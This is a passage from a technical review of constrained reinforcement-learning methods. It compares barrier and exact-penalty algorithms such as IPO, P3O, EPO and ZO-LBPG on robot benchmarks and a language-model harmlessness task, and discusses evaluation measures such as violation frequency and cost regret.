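With low noise, ZO-LBPG closed about 60 per cent of the initial gap in reward, while the primal-dual method closed about 94 per cent. The barrier itself accounts for at most 0.15 of ZO-LBPG's shortfall, since there were three constraints and the weight 1/t was 0.05. The remaining 0.43 or more comes from cautious margins and short steps. Doubling the number of answer pairs reduced the shortfall to 0.48, and removing the coupling raised it to 0.65, with no violations in either case. Better estimates can therefore recover some of the lost reward without giving up safety.

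Most of the primal-dual method's violations had a different cause, its oscillating multipliers, since coupled rollouts lowered the share of infeasible policies only from 66.6 to 64.1 per cent. Its average margin over the second half of training was close to zero, consistent with its theoretical guarantee. The researchers had chosen its step sizes to bring that average near zero, but every setting they tried left between 33 and 83 per cent of policies infeasible.

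The second experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. The researchers froze the model and trained an adapter with only eight parameters. They used two existing scoring models instead of human judges. The harmlessness score ran from 0 to 5, with a threshold of 2.25. Each method ran for 300 updates with three random seeds.

ZO-LBPG raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74 while its safety margin fell from 0.89 to about 0.17. None of its policies had a negative estimated margin. The primal-dual method reached a helpfulness of 2.94, but 43.5 per cent of its policies had negative estimated margins, and the worst was −0.51. Training on helpfulness alone reached 3.52 and lowered the margin to about −0.9 within 60 updates.

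These margins are estimates with a standard error of about 0.05. ZO-LBPG's smallest estimated margin was 0.025, which is too close to zero to establish that that policy was safe. But the lowest of 900 estimates would often fall about three standard errors below the true value, so the true margin may never have dropped much below 0.17. For the primal-dual method, 31.3 per cent of policies had estimated margins at least two standard errors below zero, which is too many for noise to explain.

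The primal-dual method's feasible policies had an average helpfulness of 2.86, still above ZO-LBPG's 2.74. A developer who needs only a safe final model could therefore run the primal-dual method, measure the margins and keep one of the feasible policies. ZO-LBPG has an advantage only when the intermediate policies must also be safe.

The method also needs more judgments than human annotators could plausibly supply. With 256 simulated judges per question, each update of the language model used about 524,000 judgments, and one run used about 157 million. A practical version would therefore have to rely on a learned scoring model, which the method was designed to avoid.

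### How realistic a known safe start is

An untrained network is unlikely to be a safe starting policy for a robot. The initial policies in Point-Gather and P3O's navigation task both broke their limits, and random movement on a real machine is likely to be worse. A hand-built controller is more promising, but whether a simple one is safe depends on the task. Standing still is safe for a wheeled robot in an empty corridor but not for a car in moving traffic, and a two-legged robot may need a good controller just to avoid falling.

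Training in simulation first can provide a safe starting policy. Usmanova and colleagues did something similar when they trained an agent on an easier goal before switching to a harder one. But a safety margin measured in simulation may not hold on hardware, where friction, delays and sensor errors are different. The theorems require a margin on the real system and give no method for obtaining one.

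A safe start is easier to find for a language model. A model that refuses every request meets most limits on harmful answers, although it gives the algorithm little to learn from. The ZO-LBPG paper suggests starting from a model that has already been trained to imitate good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Developers can also score the model's answers before anyone else reads them, so checking its margin is much less dangerous than testing a robot.

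But the paper's experiment does not test whether an ordinary fine-tuned model is safe enough to start from, because the researchers built the starting policy to be safe. They compared the model's internal activations on 256 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, found the direction that separated them, and set the adapter to push the model towards the safe side. With the threshold at 2.25, this gave the initial margin of 0.89.

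Whether the starting model counts as safe depends as much on the threshold as on the model. If the requirement is that training must not make the model much more harmful than it already is, a developer can set the limit slightly looser than the current model's score, which guarantees that the starting model meets it. If a regulator or a customer sets an absolute limit, the current model may fail it, and an earlier phase then has to reduce the harm. With several limits, such as toxicity and privacy, the starting model must meet all of them with room to spare.

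## What direct comparisons have found

Zhang and colleagues left IPO out of P3O's experiments, so the original papers do not show which of the two standard algorithms works better. In 2026, Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods, including both IPO and P3O, to evaluate CSPO. The twelve also include Gao and colleagues' Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization, the only algorithm called EPO below.

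### Twelve methods on nine tasks

The tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot problems. In five locomotion tasks, a robot receives reward for moving forward and incurs cost for moving too fast. In four navigation tasks, it receives reward for reaching goals and incurs cost for entering unsafe regions. The cost limit was 25 on every task.

Each method trained for ten million steps, in 500 epochs of 20,000 steps, with five random seeds. All ran in OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, with networks of the same size. The shared code removes many incidental differences between methods.

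The scores below are interquartile means (averages of the middle half of the results) over the last 100 epochs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Task | IPO reward | IPO cost | EPO reward | EPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,123.6 ± 98.8 | 26.6 ± 0.9 | 2,754.6 ± 113.4 | 13.9 ± 1.1 |
| Humanoid | 6,270.3 ± 289.6 | 30.4 ± 4.2 | 5,745.7 ± 110.5 | 13.1 ± 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,825.7 ± 326.9 | 23.8 ± 0.8 | 2,102.1 ± 117.8 | 10.9 ± 2.9 |
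| Hopper | 186.0 ± 9.4 | 27.1 ± 2.8 | 1,340.5 ± 131.8 | 12.1 ± 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 45.3 ± 7.4 | 25.6 ± 1.4 | 41.9 ± 4.4 | 19.2 ± 0.9 |
| CarButton | 1.13 ± 0.76 | 34.7 ± 1.0 | 0.14 ± 0.60 | 24.2 ± 1.3 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 ± 0.8 | 27.1 ± 0.6 | 25.1 ± 1.2 | 25.2 ± 0.5 |
| PointButton | 7.9 ± 1.3 | 28.6 ± 0.9 | 6.4 ± 1.4 | 24.3 ± 3.8 |
| PointGoal | 23.4 ± 0.8 | 27.5 ± 0.5 | 20.2 ± 1.0 | 24.6 ± 1.4 |

IPO's average cost is over the limit of 25 on eight of the nine tasks. On Hopper and Swimmer the confidence interval includes the limit, so the excess could be chance, but on the other six it does not. EPO's average cost is over the limit only on CarGoal, by 0.2, which is less than the margin of error. On four of the five locomotion tasks EPO's average cost is about half the limit, and it earns less reward than IPO on seven of the nine tasks.

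CSPO stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks and earned more reward than IPO on seven of them, so IPO's extra cost did not generally bring a higher reward. On PointGoal, for example, CSPO earned a reward of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7. HalfCheetah is the only task on which both IPO and EPO met the limit. EPO earned more reward there at less than half of IPO's cost, but their reward intervals overlap.

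On Hopper, IPO learned almost nothing and still exceeded the cost limit. P3O earned a reward of 1,255 ± 246 at a cost of 24.4 ± 1.7, just under the limit, which is where an exact penalty should keep the policy. EPO earned about as much reward at half the cost, so P3O gained little on this task from running close to the limit.

IPO's worst violation, on CarButton, is weak evidence against barriers in particular, because several other kinds of method also did badly on that task. CPO's cost was 33.3 and C-TRPO's was 34.8. PPO with Stooke and colleagues' damped multiplier, which the paper calls CPPO-PID, had a cost of 32.7 and a negative reward. EPO met the limit, but its reward was indistinguishable from zero.

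C-TRPO's results suggest that where the barrier is placed in the algorithm matters. C-TRPO puts the barrier in the distance between policies instead of in the objective, and it stayed within the limit on all five locomotion tasks. On Humanoid its cost was 15.9, about half of IPO's, although its reward was lower, at 5,451. It did worse on the navigation tasks, where it met the limit only on PointGoal.

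### How a barrier method can finish over its limit

An unsafe start, a noisy cost estimate or an overlong step can each make a barrier method exceed its cost limit. An unsafe start probably does not explain IPO's costs on Ant and Humanoid, because an untrained robot can hardly run fast enough to exceed the speed limit. The remaining explanations are noise, step size and the library's implementation of the barrier.

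OmniSafe's *Penalty Function Algorithms*, the library's reference page for IPO and P3O, describes an IPO objective that subtracts a cost term from the reward advantage. The coefficient of the cost term is

κ / (limit − measured cost + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, this is the barrier's implied multiplier, 1/(t × margin), with κ = 1/t. (This κ is the weight of the barrier and not the rate of an exact penalty.)

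This formula uses the measured cost of the policy that collected the data, so the coefficient stays the same throughout an update. In IPO's original objective, the multiplier rises as the predicted cost approaches the limit. In the one-state example, where p is the probability of the risky action and the limit is 0.2, suppose t = 50 and the current policy has p = 0.17. The margin is 0.03, so the coefficient is 0.67. Raising p adds more reward than this penalty subtracts, so the objective is still rising when p passes 0.2. The original barrier objective would stop the update at p = 0.18. A fixed coefficient can correct the policy only after the next batch, when the cost may already be too high.

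Once the measured cost exceeds the limit, the coefficient turns negative, as the barrier's own multiplier does, and raising the cost improves the objective. OmniSafe's reference page gives no separate rule for this case. If the code followed the formula literally, we would expect costs to keep rising after the first violation, but IPO's average costs were within 4 of the limit on seven of the nine tasks. The code may therefore treat negative coefficients differently.

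One simple rule would be to replace any negative or very large coefficient with a fixed maximum, M. A policy over the limit would then follow the gradient

∇J(π) − M × ∇C(π)

This is the gradient of an exact penalty with rate M. The combined method would resemble the log-barrier extension that Yang and colleagues use, and like that extension, it could not enforce the limit if M were below λ*. A high final cost under such a rule might mean only that M was too small, so it would not be evidence against the theory of the log barrier, which assumes that the multiplier can grow without bound.

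It is also unclear which parameter Belouadah and colleagues mean by the "penalty factor" of 10 they list for IPO. If it is κ in OmniSafe's formula, the barrier is very soft. Its multiplier reaches 1 at a margin of 10, so with λ* = 1 the policy should settle at a cost of about 15. It would then be surprising for IPO to exceed the limit of 25 on eight tasks, which would point to a problem in the implementation. If the factor is t, the barrier is sharp, and with λ* = 1 the target margin would be 0.1. An epoch has about 20 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps, far too few to measure an average cost of 25 that precisely, so IPO would often cross the limit because of noise alone. That would point to the difficulty the theory predicts for large t.

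OmniSafe's P3O may also differ from the published algorithm. Its documented cost term is the plain surrogate, ρ times the cost advantage, without the clipping that Zhang and colleagues added. The unclipped version can recover faster from a violation, unless the limit on KL divergence ends the update first, but it also relies more on the surrogate where the surrogate is least accurate.

### Ranks that change with the author

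Liu and colleagues found that IPO had a higher reward and a lower cost than CPO on all three of their main tasks. In the 2026 comparison, IPO again had a higher reward than CPO on Ant and Humanoid, but it exceeded the cost limit on both, with costs of 26.6 and 30.4. CPO stayed well within the limit, with costs of 19.6 and 18.3. The original IPO also exceeded its limit in the IPO group's later CLARA experiments.

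Liu and colleagues searched for a suitable t for IPO on each task, whereas Belouadah and colleagues used one penalty factor for all nine tasks. A search might have brought IPO within its limits in the second study. Training with a stricter limit might also have helped. On PointGoal, where IPO overshot by 2.5, a training limit of 22 might have produced a cost below 25. Belouadah and colleagues' comparison therefore shows how IPO performs in one library with one setting, which is still useful to someone who wants an algorithm that needs no tuning.

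P3O's results also vary between papers. In its own paper, it had the highest reward on both single-limit tasks and finished close to the limit. OmniSafe's *Case Study* compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and PCPO (a variant of CPO that projects unsafe policies back towards the feasible set) on four tasks with five seeds. It describes P3O as "relatively conservative", with lower costs and rewards. But on Hopper in the 2026 comparison, P3O finished near the limit and earned about twice as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, although their wide confidence intervals overlap.

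Noisy cost estimates, or differences in how reward and cost advantages are scaled, could make P3O appear conservative in one study but not in another, even with the same κ.

*Embedding Safety into RL* reports that its method, C-TRPO, reduces violations while keeping returns competitive. The 2026 locomotion results support the claim about violations, but the navigation results do not. In the same paper, Milosevic and colleagues say that trust-region methods often satisfy constraints less well than barrier penalties do. However, CPO, a trust-region method, had lower costs on Ant and Humanoid than IPO, a barrier penalty.

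EPO's results fit its design better, since it raises its penalty factor after each batch and its smooth penalty applies even to policies inside the limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on hard safety constraints, reports that large penalties can make policies too cautious to complete their tasks, and that policies have difficulty recovering from this caution, particularly when costs are rare or take only two values. EPO's half-used allowances look like a mild case of the same caution. But the 2026 paper's table of settings has no column for EPO, so a reader cannot tell how much a slower increase in the penalty would have helped.

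The C3PO experiments come closer to isolating a single change. Milosevic and colleagues compared C3PO with P3O, Dey and colleagues' permeable barrier, two primal-dual methods, CPO and C-TRPO, and report that C3PO performed better and enforced constraints more tightly. With w = 1, C3PO's objective is exactly P3O's, so if both use the same schedule for κ, comparing the two mainly tests whether the penalty should begin before the limit. The experiments did not include IPO, so they do not compare an exact penalty with a plain log barrier.

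Papers that introduce a method usually report that it outperforms the alternatives. In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) claim that their method performs better and satisfies constraints better than their baselines on most tasks. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces the algorithm IP3O and reports that it complied best with a limit of 25 on every Bullet Safety Gymnasium robot task except CarReach. On Safety Gymnasium, IP3O's violations were slightly higher than those of the best method. The paper attributes this to setting the algorithm's parameter α to 0.1, rather than the 1.0 used in the tests where IP3O did best.

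Belouadah and colleagues likewise gave CSPO one correction strength for locomotion and another for navigation. On HalfCheetah, a locomotion task, CSPO earned 2,008, while FOCOPS earned 2,871 within the limit, and CPPO-PID, C-TRPO and EPO also earned more than CSPO. These results contradict Belouadah and colleagues' claim that CSPO consistently achieves the best returns in locomotion. Their conference poster lists six of the nine tasks and omits HalfCheetah. For Hopper, it gives the best baseline's reward as 1,559, although C-TRPO earned 1,597 within the limit in the paper.

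The conference abstract by Belouadah and colleagues claims an average improvement of 15.6 per cent in constrained returns. Such averages are unreliable when a reward is close to zero. On the poster, CSPO's 0.7 against 0.3 on CarButton would count as a 133 per cent gain, compared with 3 per cent on Ant.

None of this gives the researchers a reason to favour either EPO or IPO, so their comparison of those two is more credible than their claims for CSPO. However, they also had little reason to tune either one well.

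### What final averages hide

CSPO finished Ant with an average cost of 24.5, within the limit, but Belouadah and colleagues count about 123 violations per training run. PPO-Lagrangian had 122 on the same task and took an average of 14 epochs to recover. These counts must refer to epochs over the limit rather than separate excursions, since 122 excursions of 14 epochs each would not fit into a 500-epoch run. A policy can therefore end training within the limit on average after exceeding it in about a quarter of all epochs.

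The paper defines three measures of what happens during training:

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs with a cost over the limit, counted after the first 30 per cent of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.
- Reward preservation is the reward after recovery divided by the reward before it.

Methods with similar numbers of violations can differ in time to safety. On Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian were over the limit about equally often, but CSPO recovered in 5.2 epochs on average, while PPO-Lagrangian took 14. CSPO had the shortest recovery time on six tasks and APPO on the other three. Reward preservation was less informative; on PointGoal, for instance, it was between 0.98 and 1.00 for all six methods with reported recovery figures.

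Those six are CSPO, APPO and four methods with learned multipliers or projections. They do not include IPO, P3O or EPO, so the measures do not yet show whether an exact penalty recovers faster than a barrier, or how often either fails during training. ZO-LBPG's experiments measured the share of unsafe policies for a barrier method, but compared that method only with a primal-dual method.

Time to safety can also make a method that never recovers look better than it is. If a policy crosses the limit and stays over it until training ends, that violation has no recovery time to include in the average. The measure is useful only alongside violation frequency.

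The C-TRPO paper proposes cost regret, which adds up the size of every violation over training. With one limit d, it is

max(0, C(π₀) − d) + max(0, C(π₁) − d) + … + max(0, C(π_K₋₁) − d)

where K is the number of training iterations. Unlike an average cost, this sum does not let a very cautious policy cancel an unsafe one. But it can still give the same score to very different runs. Consider two runs of 100 policies in the one-state example. The first stays at p = 0.208. The second stays at the limit, p = 0.2, except for one policy with p = 1.

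| Measure | p = 0.208 throughout | p = 0.2, with one policy at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Cost regret | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Violation frequency | 100% | 1% |
| Largest violation | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| Time to safety | never recovers | 1 update |

The two runs are equally bad if each unit of cost does the same damage. If damage grows faster than cost, the second run is worse, and the largest violation shows this. OmniSafe uses the largest violation as one of its measures of stability in the *Case Study*, but its plots of episode rewards and costs leave out points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which may include the most dangerous episodes.

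Five seeds are also too few to detect occasional failures. If one training run in five goes badly wrong, all five runs will succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Even ordinary variation between seeds can be large. CSPO's reward on Swimmer was 91.4 ± 56.3, an interval that includes IPO's 45.3. An interquartile mean helps to estimate typical reward because it reduces the influence of a single bad seed, but when applied to cost it discards the highest values.

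More seeds would not solve the problem of rare, severe harm. Suppose one episode in 10,000 ends in an accident with a cost of 1,000. Such accidents add only 0.1 to the expected cost per episode, so a policy can easily meet a limit of 25 despite them. With 20 episodes per epoch, the last 100 epochs contain 2,000 episodes, which have about an 18 per cent chance of including an accident. One accident would raise its epoch's average cost by 50, but an interquartile mean over epochs would probably discard that epoch as an outlier. Even 2,000 episodes without an accident show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the accident rate is below about one in 670.

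Averages can also hide frequent harm that is concentrated in particular cases. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" in language models. A model can meet an average limit because excessive caution on some prompts offsets harmful answers to others. Barriers and penalties on expected cost both have this problem because they depend only on the average. A comparison of IPO and P3O that reported only average cost would miss it, since detecting it requires the distribution of cost across prompts or starting states.

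A fairer comparison of IPO and P3O would also run each method at several cost limits and plot its reward against its measured cost. Belouadah and colleagues exclude any method with an average cost above 25 from their ranking, so on Humanoid they exclude PPO-Lagrangian, at 25.5, as well as IPO, at 30.4. Plotting a curve for each method would show whether IPO gets less reward than P3O at the same cost or only needs a lower target.
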